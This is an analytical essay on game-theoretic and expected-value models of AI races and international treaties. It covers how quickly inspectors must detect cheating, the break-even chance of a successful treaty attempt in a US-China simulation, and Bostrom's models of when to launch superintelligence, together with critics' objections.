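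Inspectors can make cheating unattractive by catching it early. If a country detects a violation at once, the race resumes with both sides about level, and s is close to 50%. Suppose, for illustration, that each month of undetected work adds five percentage points to the cheater's chance. With u at 1.5 and q at 10%, cheating is worth 0.81 if detection takes two months and 1.08 if it takes six. The treaty is stable if inspectors need less than about 4.8 months to detect cheating.

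How soon cheating would be noticed is uncertain. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one in every thousand new chips for tampering, which would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips but only about a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100. For secret data centers, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis, which found that inspectors could detect a facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Smaller facilities might also be detectable, but the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 such chips outside monitored buildings, which is far below the size this analysis shows inspectors could find. Determined concealment could make even larger facilities hard to detect.

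Stricter technology can raise the reward for cheating. Under an agreement that only verifies what chips are doing, each country keeps unrestricted computing power and can respond quickly to a violation. Aarne and Petrie expect this to keep s near 50%, although it also means a collapse would set off a very fast race. If the chips block forbidden work, cheating is harder, but a country that gets around the block will compete against rivals whose chips are still restricted. A software flaw that unlocked huge numbers of chips at once would be especially valuable to whoever found it first.

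A treaty may also become easier to break as it ages. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, because it had been making most of its progress by learning from the leader and now has less to learn. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project begun in month 24 would need only 5.7 months to catch up, and inspectors would have much less time to find it.

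In the model, each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the pause. With the example's numbers, the cost of enough monitoring exceeds that gain after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the pause last 31.8 months, while doubling it would prevent the pause from starting. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts, but all are shorter than the five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A treaty that also froze each country's stock of chips would remove this time limit.

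In the model, a treaty is harder to police when the rivals are more closely matched. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Roussel and colleagues similarly find that equal rivals need a higher C before they will pause without trust.

Abraham and colleagues show how a chance to respond can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example from their model, where finishing first is worth 100 and second 20, hurrying alone gives a 70% chance of finishing first and the shared loss is 10, both countries hurry if they choose only once. Suppose instead that they choose again each round until AGI arrives, and that if one hurries, both will hurry from then on. Ignoring any gains before AGI arrives, patience is worth 60 to each country. Hurrying is worth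 66 if AGI arrives before the rival can respond and 50 if it arrives afterwards. Hurrying is therefore the better choice only if the chance that AGI arrives before the rival responds is above 62.5%.

This favors early agreements and quick detection. The threat of retaliation is stronger when AGI is far off, because a cheater will probably face retaliation long before it can win, and it deters little when AGI could arrive any month. The threat also fails if everyone knows which round will be the last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so there is no point in holding back in the round before, and so on back to the start.

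Secrecy inside AI companies weakens the threat too. Fudenberg and Koh extend their two-firm model so that each firm's newest capabilities stay hidden for a fixed period before release. A longer delay lets a cheater build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so restraint is harder to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers firms that prefer to stop if and only if their rivals do. When they cannot observe each other perfectly, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will give up first.

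### Why other models still predict a race

Root predicts mutual sabotage from starting payoffs that are mainly economic and leave out shared catastrophe. Adding AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds cumulative risks to everyone, such as misuse and misalignment. Repetition can ease rivalry in Abraham and colleagues' model, so repeated interaction alone is not enough to predict whether rivals will cooperate.

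In the one-shot version of Abraham and colleagues' model, mutual acceleration is always an equilibrium because the full shared loss applies as soon as either country accelerates. A country that believes its rival is already accelerating therefore expects no added danger from doing the same.

The "suicide region" in the December 2025 model depends on the assumptions that catastrophe is equally likely and equally harmful whoever deploys, and that the second player gets almost nothing. If the two players shared the prize equally, neither would have a reason to hurry.

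Dropping the assumption that both sides are equally safe makes this race worse. Suppose D is nine times W, and each side puts its own chance of losing control at 10% and its rival's at 20%. At most one of them can be right about being the safer developer. For each side, going first brings an expected gain of 0.9W from winning. It also seems to avert an expected loss of 0.9W by keeping a less careful rival from building. Believing it is the safer developer therefore doubles each side's incentive to race, and that incentive grows as catastrophe gets worse.

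*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number, they all keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a company would suffer from a rival's catastrophe even if it stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win.

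This result depends mostly on two assumptions: a dollar spent on speed can't be spent on safety, and staying out of the race offers no protection. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that one participant can achieve more than the December 2025 model suggests. If a company can credibly commit to moving more carefully, its rivals will slow down as well. They also find that limiting resources can backfire. When there are only a few companies, giving each of them more resources can reduce the danger, because they spend part of the increase on safety. This effect would matter for a treaty that capped computing power but let a few companies keep racing, though not for one that stopped them all.

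Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is at the other end of the range. Their result depends on assuming that the dangers of a race, including war and loss of control, cancel out most of the value of winning it. In their example, a country would therefore lose by cheating even if nobody found out. Inspectors would still be useful, but only to reassure each side that the other understands this.

### Whether winning brings domination

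Much of this disagreement is about how much a winner would gain. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right to doubt that a winner could dominate the losers completely, u is smaller. When q is 10%, cutting u from 1.5 to 1.2 raises the chance a cheater needs from 74% to 93%, and below about 1.1 cheating is never worthwhile.

However, a winner that cannot dominate also does less harm to the loser, so a country has less to fear from the race that follows a broken treaty. Suppose both stakes are halved, with W falling from 0.5 to 0.25 and L rising from −1 to −0.5, while D stays at 1. A cheater then needs an 81% chance of winning, which is less than 93% but still more than 74%. On these figures, doubts about domination make a treaty more stable even after counting both effects.

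Someone who expects the race to end in total domination will reach the opposite conclusion. If winning is worth three times as much as compliance and q is 10%, a cheater needs only a 37% chance of winning to justify cheating, and even instant detection would not deter an equal rival. The treaty would hold only if cheating brought a penalty beyond the resumption of the race, or if q were above 33%.

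## How likely a treaty attempt must be to succeed

A government can decide to seek a treaty, but whether it gets one also depends on its rival. Let R be the value of racing without trying for a treaty, T the value of a treaty that both sides sign and keep, and F the value of an attempt that fails. If s is the chance of success, the attempt is worth sT + (1 − s)F. This is more than R when s(T − F) is more than R − F, so as long as a treaty is better than a failed attempt, the break-even chance of success is

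s* = (R − F)/(T − F).

The numerator is how much worse a failed attempt is than racing from the start, and the denominator is how much better success is than failure. In the invented example that compared four options, racing was worth −10, a treaty 0, and a failed attempt, which lowered the country's odds of winning, −17.2. That makes s* 7.2/17.2, or 42%, so an attempt with a 25% chance of success was worse than racing. If a failed attempt had been no worse than racing, s* would have been zero and any chance of a treaty would have justified trying.

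If s* is negative, even an attempt certain to fail would be better than racing. If a race is worth more than the treaty and failure is worse than the treaty, s* is above 100% and no attempt makes sense.

### A simulation of a race with China

In 2024 a pseudonymous writer published a Monte Carlo simulation that makes this comparison for the United States and China. It draws each uncertain input at random many thousands of times and averages the results. On its scale, extinction has a value of 0, and a future in which a multinational consortium builds advanced AI with no rivals and no time pressure has an average value of 1. The "treaty" is therefore an agreement to build AI together and slowly, about 20 years later than in a race, not a permanent halt.

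The simulation counts as a catastrophe anything that destroys humanity's future potential, and values it like extinction. Its average inputs are as follows.

| Outcome | Risk of catastrophe | Value if there is no catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US wins a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.640 |
| The US stands back and China builds | 15% | 0.85 | 0.723 |
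| The consortium builds | 2% | 1.00 | 0.980 |

The author gave China a higher risk than the United States mainly because concern about alignment seemed to have less influence there. If the United States stands back, China takes about four years longer and is somewhat more careful, so its risk falls from 20% to 15%.

The simulation's median date for advanced AI in a race is about 2037, which is now outdated. This matters less because the simulation gives no value to delay in itself, so the dates affect the result only by determining who finishes first. China's dates are one year later on average, but both countries' dates are spread over decades and the simulation draws them independently, so the United States wins only about 53% of the time.

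The means are enough to reproduce the result. A race is worth 0.53 × 0.855 + 0.47 × 0.640 = 0.754. Getting the consortium is worth 0.980, while a failed attempt, which in the simulation leaves the United States standing back while China builds, is worth 0.723. An attempt therefore matches the race in expected value when its chance of getting the consortium is (0.754 − 0.723)/(0.980 − 0.723), or about 12%.

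The author found that racing was better than standing back. A treaty attempt with a 10% chance of success was worth 0.748, slightly less than racing, and one with a 20% chance was worth 0.774, slightly more. In the summary, the author concludes that advocating the consortium is worthwhile at 20% or above, but 20% was only the next figure tested after 10%. On these inputs, an attempt with a 15% chance would also be better than racing.

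### Changing one input at a time

The next table recalculates s* from the means, changing one input in each row. These are not outputs of the original simulation.

| Change | Race | Failed attempt | Consortium | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.754 | 0.723 | 0.980 | 12% |
| US chance of winning 50% | 0.748 | 0.723 | 0.980 | 10% |
| US chance of winning 75% | 0.801 | 0.723 | 0.980 | 31% |
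| Consortium's risk 10% | 0.754 | 0.723 | 0.900 | 18% |
| China's risk 20% when the US stands back | 0.754 | 0.680 | 0.980 | 25% |
| China's risk 10% when the US stands back | 0.754 | 0.765 | 0.980 | any chance will do |
| US risk 15% in a race | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.980 | 2% |
| US risk 20% in a race | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.980 | any chance will do |

How likely a treaty attempt must be to succeed depends heavily on the American chance of winning the race. If that chance is 75%, a 20% chance of a treaty is no longer enough to justify the attempt. An article in Lawfare argues that the two countries should race less if they are neck and neck, and these calculations support that. If the American chance of winning is below 38%, racing is worse even than standing back.

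53% does look low for a country with a clear lead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at ten times China's and growing. But computing power is only one factor, and ChinaTalk's estimate implies that China can partly copy the American lead, which makes that lead worth less than the hardware suggests.

The American risk in a race has an even stronger effect. At about 16%, racing and standing back are equally good, and above that the United States should try for the consortium however poor its chances. Informed people's estimates of this risk differ by tens of percentage points, so a change from 10% to 16% is small.

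The author's own estimates are well past this point. The author later commented that the simulation used figures suited to a typical reader, and gave a personal probability of catastrophe of about 60%, mostly from scenarios with a race, and about 45% without one. If the risk is 60% whoever wins the race and 45% if the United States stands back, racing is worth 0.352 and standing back is worth 0.468, which reverses the finding that racing is better.

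### The difference in risk matters more than its level

The author's personal estimates favor restraint because of the 15-point gap in risk between racing and not racing, not because 60% is so high. If the risk were 60% in every case, including under the consortium, racing would be worth 0.352, standing back 0.340 and the consortium 0.400. Racing would then beat standing back again, and the attempt would need about a 20% chance of success. That threshold is higher than under the original inputs, even though catastrophe is far more likely.

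The level of risk can even change without affecting s*. If the original inputs also included a 50% chance that AI destroys everyone whatever any government does, perhaps because nobody can solve alignment in time, the chance of survival would halve under every option. The four risks would rise from 10%, 20%, 15% and 2% to 55%, 60%, 57.5% and 51%. R, F and T would also halve, so s* would still be 12%.

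Strictly speaking, the comparison depends on the ratio between the chances of survival. A five-point reduction in risk is worth more when the chance of survival is 50% than when it is 90%, because it raises that chance by a larger proportion. This is why the gaps in the last example could be halved without changing the answer.

The simulation's result in favor of racing depends on a very small difference in risk. With a 53% chance of an American win, the average risk in a race is 14.7%, compared with 15% if the United States stands back. Racing therefore doesn't increase the risk, and it gives the United States a chance of winning. If a race made each country's AI just 3.6 percentage points more dangerous than the simulation assumes, that advantage would disappear.

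Other models imply much larger differences. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies during a "takeoff", the period from AI that automates programming for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies put half of their computing power into making AI more capable and finish the takeoff in 18 months. If they all followed a rule that served their joint interests, that share would fall to almost nothing and the takeoff would last 69 months, leaving much more time for safety research.

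If the risk of catastrophe at racing speed is 75%, the common rule reduces it by 69 percentage points, to 5.8%. If the risk is 25%, the rule reduces it by 21 points, to 3.8%. Unlike in the example with an unavoidable danger, a lower risk at racing speed here means a smaller reduction from the rule, because most of the danger comes from haste. Gan took the 75% and 25% from other forecasters and calls the calibration illustrative, so the model shows what follows if time for safety research is very valuable, not whether anyone can forecast the difference.

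### When several inputs change together

Using the mean of each input reproduces the simulation's result because the simulation draws its inputs independently. But an analyst who puts the American risk above 10% will usually have a reason that applies to other developers too, such as believing that alignment is harder than assumed in the simulation.

Suppose the odds of catastrophe are twice as high in every case. The American risk in a race rises from 10% to 18%, China's from 20% to 33%, the risk when the United States stands back from 15% to 26%, and the consortium's from 2% to 4%. Racing is then worth 0.663 and standing back 0.628. Racing is still better, even though the American risk is above 16%, the threshold at which racing loses its advantage in the one-at-a-time test. That threshold is correct only for someone who raises the estimate of American risk and leaves every other estimate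 unchanged. The treaty attempt's break-even chance of success falls only slightly, from 12% to 10%.

Changes to the estimates can also reinforce each other. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance of getting the consortium. If the American chance of winning is 60%, s* is 18% and the attempt is worthwhile. The result is the same if the only change is that the consortium's risk is 10%. If both changes are made, s* is 26% and the official should race. Someone who admires American companies and distrusts international bodies may well hold both views.

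*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (2019), a review of practice across many fields, criticizes analysts for often exploring a model along "one-dimensional corridors" and leaving most combinations of inputs untested. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* gives a geometric proof that such tests are inefficient. The input ranges can be pictured as a box with one dimension for each input, scaled so that all sides have the same length. Tests that start at the center and change one input at a time never leave the largest ball that fits inside the box. The simulation has eight inputs of interest: the American chance of winning, four risks, and three values measured against the consortium's. With eight dimensions, the ball fills only 1.6% of the box.

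Varying all the inputs at once does not solve the problem if the analyst still treats them as independent. A standard method assigns each input a share of the variation in the result, known as a Sobol index. When inputs are correlated, these shares can overstate or understate an input's contribution. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) gives an example in which the shares of two inputs add up to more than 100%. According to *Local Polynomial Estimation for Sensitivity Analysis on Models With Correlated Inputs* (2008), this happens because the method counts the same information several times. The index still identifies which input would reduce the uncertainty most if its true value were known.

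An alternative is the Shapley value, from game theory. It averages each input's contribution over every possible order of introducing the inputs, so the shares always add up to 100%.

Gan gives an example of how much a cause's estimated share of the risk reduction depends on the order in which causes are removed. In the model, companies race too fast because they compete for a commercial prize and because each ignores most of the danger that its own speed creates for the others. Removing the competition first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule achieves. If each company first has to take full account of the danger it creates, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the competition then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. Competition's average share across the two orders is 65%.

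Varying the assumptions behind the inputs would be more useful for a treaty decision than varying the inputs themselves. One version of the calculation could assume that alignment is hard for everybody, another that haste is the main danger, and a third that American developers are unusually careful. Each assumption would change several risks at once, and the analyst could see which ones make attempting a treaty worthwhile.

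### Objections to the simulation

One critic objected that the two countries' arrival dates for advanced AI should not be independent. If advanced AI needs far more computing power than expected, it will arrive late in both countries. In the simulation, AI can be easy to build in the United States but hard to build in China, or the reverse, so the gap between their dates is often far larger than any plausible lead. The critic suggested placing China one year behind the United States, give or take about a year.

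The author had noticed the problem, later made China's date depend on the American date, and reported no perceptible change in the results. That is surprising, because if China's lag is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of one year, the United States wins 84% of the time, a race is worth 0.821, and s* is 38%. The author's revision therefore cannot have been equivalent to the critic's proposal. Correcting the model on this point strengthens the case for racing, and a 20% chance of a consortium would not be enough.

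Another critic pointed out that the simulation treats China's behavior as fixed and assumes that China will certainly build advanced AI first if the United States does not race. But a slower American program might still finish first, and China might slow down too. The author agreed but did not know how to model the possibilities in between. The critic proposed giving the United States one probability of winning if it races and another if it does not.

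Suppose the United States could still finish first after slowing down, and that its AI would be no safer than in a race. Using the means, slowing down is then better than racing if the United States keeps at least a 24% chance of finishing first. The required chance would be lower if slowing down also made American AI safer. The 24% figure uses the original 53% for a race. With 84%, the required chance would be 74%, so the two corrections have opposite effects.

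China could react by slowing down or by speeding up. Gan finds that when one of the three companies cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35% of computing power. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. But when the company restrains itself only slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize is large compared with the rest of what they stand to gain, and otherwise speed up. These figures are for companies rather than governments, so they do not transfer directly to China, but they show that no reaction is only one possibility.

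The third complaint was that the simulation assumes its conclusion. Its author had written that success in alignment seems to depend mostly on how hard the problem is and little on human effort. A critic replied that the whole objection to a race is that it favors competitors who put less effort into alignment. Another critic thought that China without a race would probably be safer than the United States in one, but the simulation ranks them the opposite way, at 15% and 10%.

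The author answered that the model does account for effort, since ending the race lowers China's risk by five percentage points and the consortium lowers the risk to 2%, but conceded that effort might matter more than that. The concession is important because standing back would be worth more than racing, 0.765 against 0.754, if China without a race were only as safe as the United States in a race, with a risk of 10%. One of these critics had independently built a rough model of the same question and could make racing come out ahead only by contorting the inputs.

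Another commenter thought the exercise was futile because so many of the inputs were guesses, and suggested ranking the outcomes from best to worst instead. The author replied that a ranking leaves out how likely each outcome is. That is true, and nobody can derive a break-even chance from a ranking. But the main finding depends on a difference of 0.03 between racing and standing back, much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs, so the simulation is better evidence about which inputs matter than about which policy is best.

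### What happens if the attempt fails

The simulation assumes that the United States stays out of the race while it seeks a consortium, even if China refuses to join. An advocate of an international project objected that a government can seek one and keep racing for as long as a major rival refuses to sign, but added that many people feel bound to act alone if a joint proposal fails. The author accepted that the analysis was aimed at people who favor stopping alone.

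If the United States returns to the race after a refusal, the only harm from a failed attempt is the lead it lost by trying. If its chance of winning falls from 53% to 48%, F is 0.743 and the required chance of success, s*, is less than 5%. If its chance of winning falls to 43%, s* is 9%. The size of the American lead also has less effect on s*. At a 75% chance of winning, s* was 31% when failure meant standing back, but it is only 6% if the United States resumes racing with a 70% chance.

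This probably matters more than any other objection, because a government can seek a treaty without committing itself to stay out of the race if the talks fail. However, the recalculation assumes that talks have no other downsides. A government that revealed secrets to inspectors, or let its best researchers leave during a pause, might lose more than a few points. And if the government gives up nothing to negotiate, its rival may not take the offer seriously.

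The fallback can also affect the chance of success. The same advocate argued that if China knew the United States would not respond to competition with competition, it would have no incentive to cooperate. Salib's argument that Washington must be ready to throttle China's progress relies on a similar incentive. If they are right, a promise to stand back whatever happens both raises s* and lowers s. An estimate of the chance of a treaty is incomplete without an assumption about what each side will do if the talks fail.

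If a company in Gan's model adopts the common rule and keeps to it even though its rivals refuse, its chance of winning the commercial prize falls from 33% to about 1%, but the lower risk of catastrophe partly makes up for this. Racing is worth 0.48, failed restraint 0.38 and a common rule 1.58, measured in units of what each surviving company keeps without the prize and including the model's small penalty for delay. By this rough calculation, the company should attempt a common rule if it has at least about an 8% chance of getting the others to join. The 8% figure is recalculated from Gan's inputs with a 75% risk of catastrophe at racing speed, and it would be lower for a company that resumed racing after a refusal.

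The value of success depends on what the agreement requires. A common rule that could delay the end of Gan's takeoff by at most 12 months would cut the risk from 75% to only 47%, while a rule without that limit would cut it to about 6%. An agreement on safety work alone could also leave much of the risk in place. If every company had to raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25% but could still choose its own speed, the companies would race faster and the risk would be 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%.

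The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, is a narrower agreement. It provides for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but sets no limit on the speed of development and no penalties. A government might reasonably think an accord like this is far more likely to be reached than a binding cap on development. In estimating expected value, it should not multiply the high value of a binding cap by the probability of getting the weaker accord.

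## How the value placed on each outcome moves the threshold

People can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to wait. Suppose superintelligence built in 2034 has a 50% chance of going well, and waiting until 2100 would raise that to 70%. An official with a person-affecting view, which counts only existing people, should want it in 2034. Most of those people will be dead by 2100, and the early launch gives them about three times as many expected years of life. An official with an impersonal view, which also counts people who may never exist, should wait if they value everyone equally, because 66 years is a tiny part of the future and 20 percentage points is a large gain in the chance that humanity has a future.

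### Counting only people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the person-affecting view to its conclusion. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. In his model q is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone. Launching now is then better than never launching if

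(1 − q) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any q below about 97%.

The threshold is again W/(W + D). Measured from a world that never builds superintelligence, the gain from winning (W) is 1,360 years and the loss from catastrophe (D) is 40, because the people AI kills lose only the years they had left. The gain is therefore 34 times the loss, whereas the LessWrong post on the prisoner's dilemma made the loss nine times the gain.

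More generally, let E₀ be the years people have left without superintelligence and E₁ the years they would have with it, and let each of the later years be k times as good as a year now. Launching beats never launching if

q < 1 − E₀/(kE₁).

If superintelligence raises remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, perhaps because aging proves hard to stop, the limit falls to 33%. It rises to 67% if life also becomes twice as good, and to 93% if it becomes ten times as good.

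Bostrom concludes that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than like Russian roulette. But few patients have to choose between surgery today and no surgery ever. Even *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a ban of unlimited duration, seems to Bostrom to favor building superintelligence eventually.

### How long a delay is worth

Bostrom's next model therefore lets the launch wait while safety research lowers the risk. Each year of waiting costs lives, since people die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the risk starts at q₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the best delay is

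t* = (1/r) × ln[q₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Some of the results are as follows, where a 10% yearly reduction means that a risk of 20% falls to 18% after a year.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
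| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay is worthwhile only if the risk starts high and falls at a moderate rate. If safety research lowers the risk quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it barely lowers the risk, people die during the delay for little benefit. When the risk is 20%, delaying another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points.

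The same formulas apply to a halt of fixed length. With an initial risk of 20%, a five-year halt is better than an immediate launch only if it brings the risk below 9.7%. At the same initial risk, a ten-year halt is worse than an immediate launch even if it removes the risk entirely. A 20-year halt could be worthwhile only if the initial risk is above 38%. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues might last decades, so by these formulas it would be worthwhile only if the initial risk is high and the treaty greatly reduces it.

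Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of losing control of AI. In the paper's illustrative scenario, an AI company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development, reaching each milestone no more than 12 months late. The chance of losing control is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. If those figures were right, and losing control meant death for everyone, the choice of moral view would hardly matter. By Bostrom's count of life-years, launching at full speed would give each person an expected 350 years, and launching a year later would give about 1,257.

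### Impatience, quality of life and age

The 97% limit depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one now. Bostrom also considers people who care less about later years. If they discount each year by 3%, the limit for launching now instead of never drops from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much. The best delay also rises, from eight months to 2.6 years if the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and from zero to 29 years if the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year.

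If life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now, the same discount rate gives a limit of 72%, and launching immediately is again the best choice in the 20% case. When the improvement is large enough, impatience even becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

The timing of a delay also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk today would be 20%. The best plan, if anyone could carry it out, is to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years before release. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice counts against a treaty that stops development today, but not against one that takes effect just before the dangerous systems are released.

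A fixed delay is also worse than one that responds to evidence. In a version of the model with imperfect safety tests, developers launch sooner when systems keep passing and later when they keep failing. A treaty with an expiry date but no safety test would lack that advantage.

The best launch date differs even among people now alive. Someone with 60 years left should accept a five-year halt if it lowers the risk from 20% to 13%, but someone with ten years left should reject it however much it lowers the risk. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or ill have less to lose and more to gain, so giving extra weight to the worst off favors an earlier launch. Better ordinary medicine would favor a later one. If it had already brought death rates down to those of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause in one scenario with a 50% initial risk would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

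### A launch date is not a treaty

Bostrom's model compares launch dates as if one person could choose among them. It includes no rivals, negotiation or cheating, so it cannot be used to rank a race against a treaty. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not imply support for any particular policy, and he lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, work might move to secret projects or less careful countries, and governments might exempt their armed forces. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that progress afterwards would be sudden and more dangerous.

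Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to pause for safety work, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. An international ban would close off some ways of evading a halt, but it might become permanent if the work could not continue anywhere. Even a small chance of that has a large effect on his figures. If a five-year halt lowered the risk from 20% to 5%, people now alive would gain about 58 expected years each, but the gain would disappear if the halt had more than a 5% chance of becoming permanent. Bostrom is more favorable to a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centers are idle.

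### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, whom Häggström and many others care about. He also doubts that it describes what living people want. He expects most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance of living to 1,000. In Bostrom's simplest model, someone who refuses a 1% risk must value a 1,400-year life at most about 1% more than the 40 years they have left. It seems more likely that such a person cares about things the model omits or does not believe the offer. Häggström would want informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone took the risk.

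Jan Kulveit made a similar objection in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy life-years leaves these wishes out. Bostrom replied that he was not defending the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks of it as one party in a "moral parliament" and wanted to know how that party would vote.

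Only strong preferences of this kind change the figures much. Suppose everyone values humanity's survival as much as 1,000 extra years of their own life. The highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never then falls from 97% to 57%, assuming humanity would survive without superintelligence. A five-year halt would need to lower a 20% risk only to 14%, rather than to 9.7%.

Another commenter argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out. The discussion then turned to how much people care about posterity. Those who thought people care little cited falling birth rates and a survey in which most people did not regard extinction as uniquely bad. Those who thought people care more cited climate policy and nuclear waste storage, which involve planning decades or centuries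 ahead. Bostrom thinks governments behave more as if they cared about present citizens than as if they cared equally about all possible people. He may well be right, but governments could still give possible future people considerable weight without giving them equal weight.

One critic drew the most awkward implication from a footnote in which Bostrom notes that q can also stand for the share of people a launch kills. A launch certain to kill 97% of humanity and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years would then be about as acceptable as a 97% chance of killing everyone. The critic thinks nearly everyone would find such a launch reprehensible. Someone who agrees can still accept the 97% gamble, but needs a reason, which the model doesn't provide, for treating shared risk differently from certain deaths.

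### Counting everyone who might live

Bostrom helped to develop the opposite view two decades earlier. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that advanced technology could support a vast number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so every year of delay loses an enormous amount of value. He still advised utilitarians to maximize safety rather than speed, because extinction would lose the whole future and delay only a small part of it.

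Suppose a good future would last a billion years, with every year worth the same. A ten-year delay would lose one part in a hundred million of that future's value. A treaty that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point would make up for a delay of roughly ten million years.

Bostrom thought in 2003 that utilitarians who count only existing people should accept a modified version of this conclusion. The modification can be large, since on his 2026 figures even a ten-year delay may be too long for these utilitarians.

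The 50% and 70% probabilities in the example with the two officials come from a calculation on LessWrong by a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI. The supporter values a future without superintelligence at $0, one where superintelligence goes well at $10²⁶, and one where it goes badly at −$10¹⁸. They put the cost of waiting from 2034 to 2100, in needless deaths and suffering, at $10²⁴, which is 1% of the value of a good outcome. On these figures, building in 2034 is worth about $5 × 10²⁵ and building in 2100 about $7 × 10²⁵.

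The dollar figures are guesses, and only the 1% matters much. Given that figure, the delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success from 50% to just 50.5%. The 20-point gain is also an assumption, and the author calls it an important premise of the case for pausing. But even if the gain were a tenth as large, waiting would still be better for someone willing to let such enormous values decide the matter.

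The calculation supports a long pause but not a permanent ban. A future without superintelligence has zero value on this scale, so building in 2034 is far better than never building, at almost any q below 100%. If there is more than about a 28% chance that the pause becomes permanent, or that some other disaster ends civilization before 2100, building in 2034 is the better choice. A commenter raised the danger of collapse, and the author doubted that including it would change the conclusion, which is correct only if the danger is below about 28%.

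The commenter also thought that a universe full of AIs pursuing their own goals might have some value. If such a future were worth half as much as a good human one, the 28% threshold would fall to 11%. The author replied that anyone who regards that outcome as good can use the formula to justify rushing. But with the post's probabilities, the AI future would have to be at least 95% as good as the human one to reverse the answer by itself.

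Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks. The people who control a launch may therefore go ahead before it is in humanity's interest.

### How much extra wealth is worth

AI could make people richer as well as extend their lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk society should accept to become richer. He supposes that AI would raise consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year but carry a one-time chance of killing everyone. His model counts people born later but discounts the future.

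The threshold depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption declines as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

| γ | Acceptable risk for 10% growth | For immediate infinite consumption | For 10% growth and half the death rate |
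|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth would add little to well-being when γ is 2. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. If an average American's well-being is 6 units a year, it can't rise above 7 in the model, however much the person consumes. Moving from 6 to 7 at once would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, after discounting, which halves the acceptable risk to 7%.

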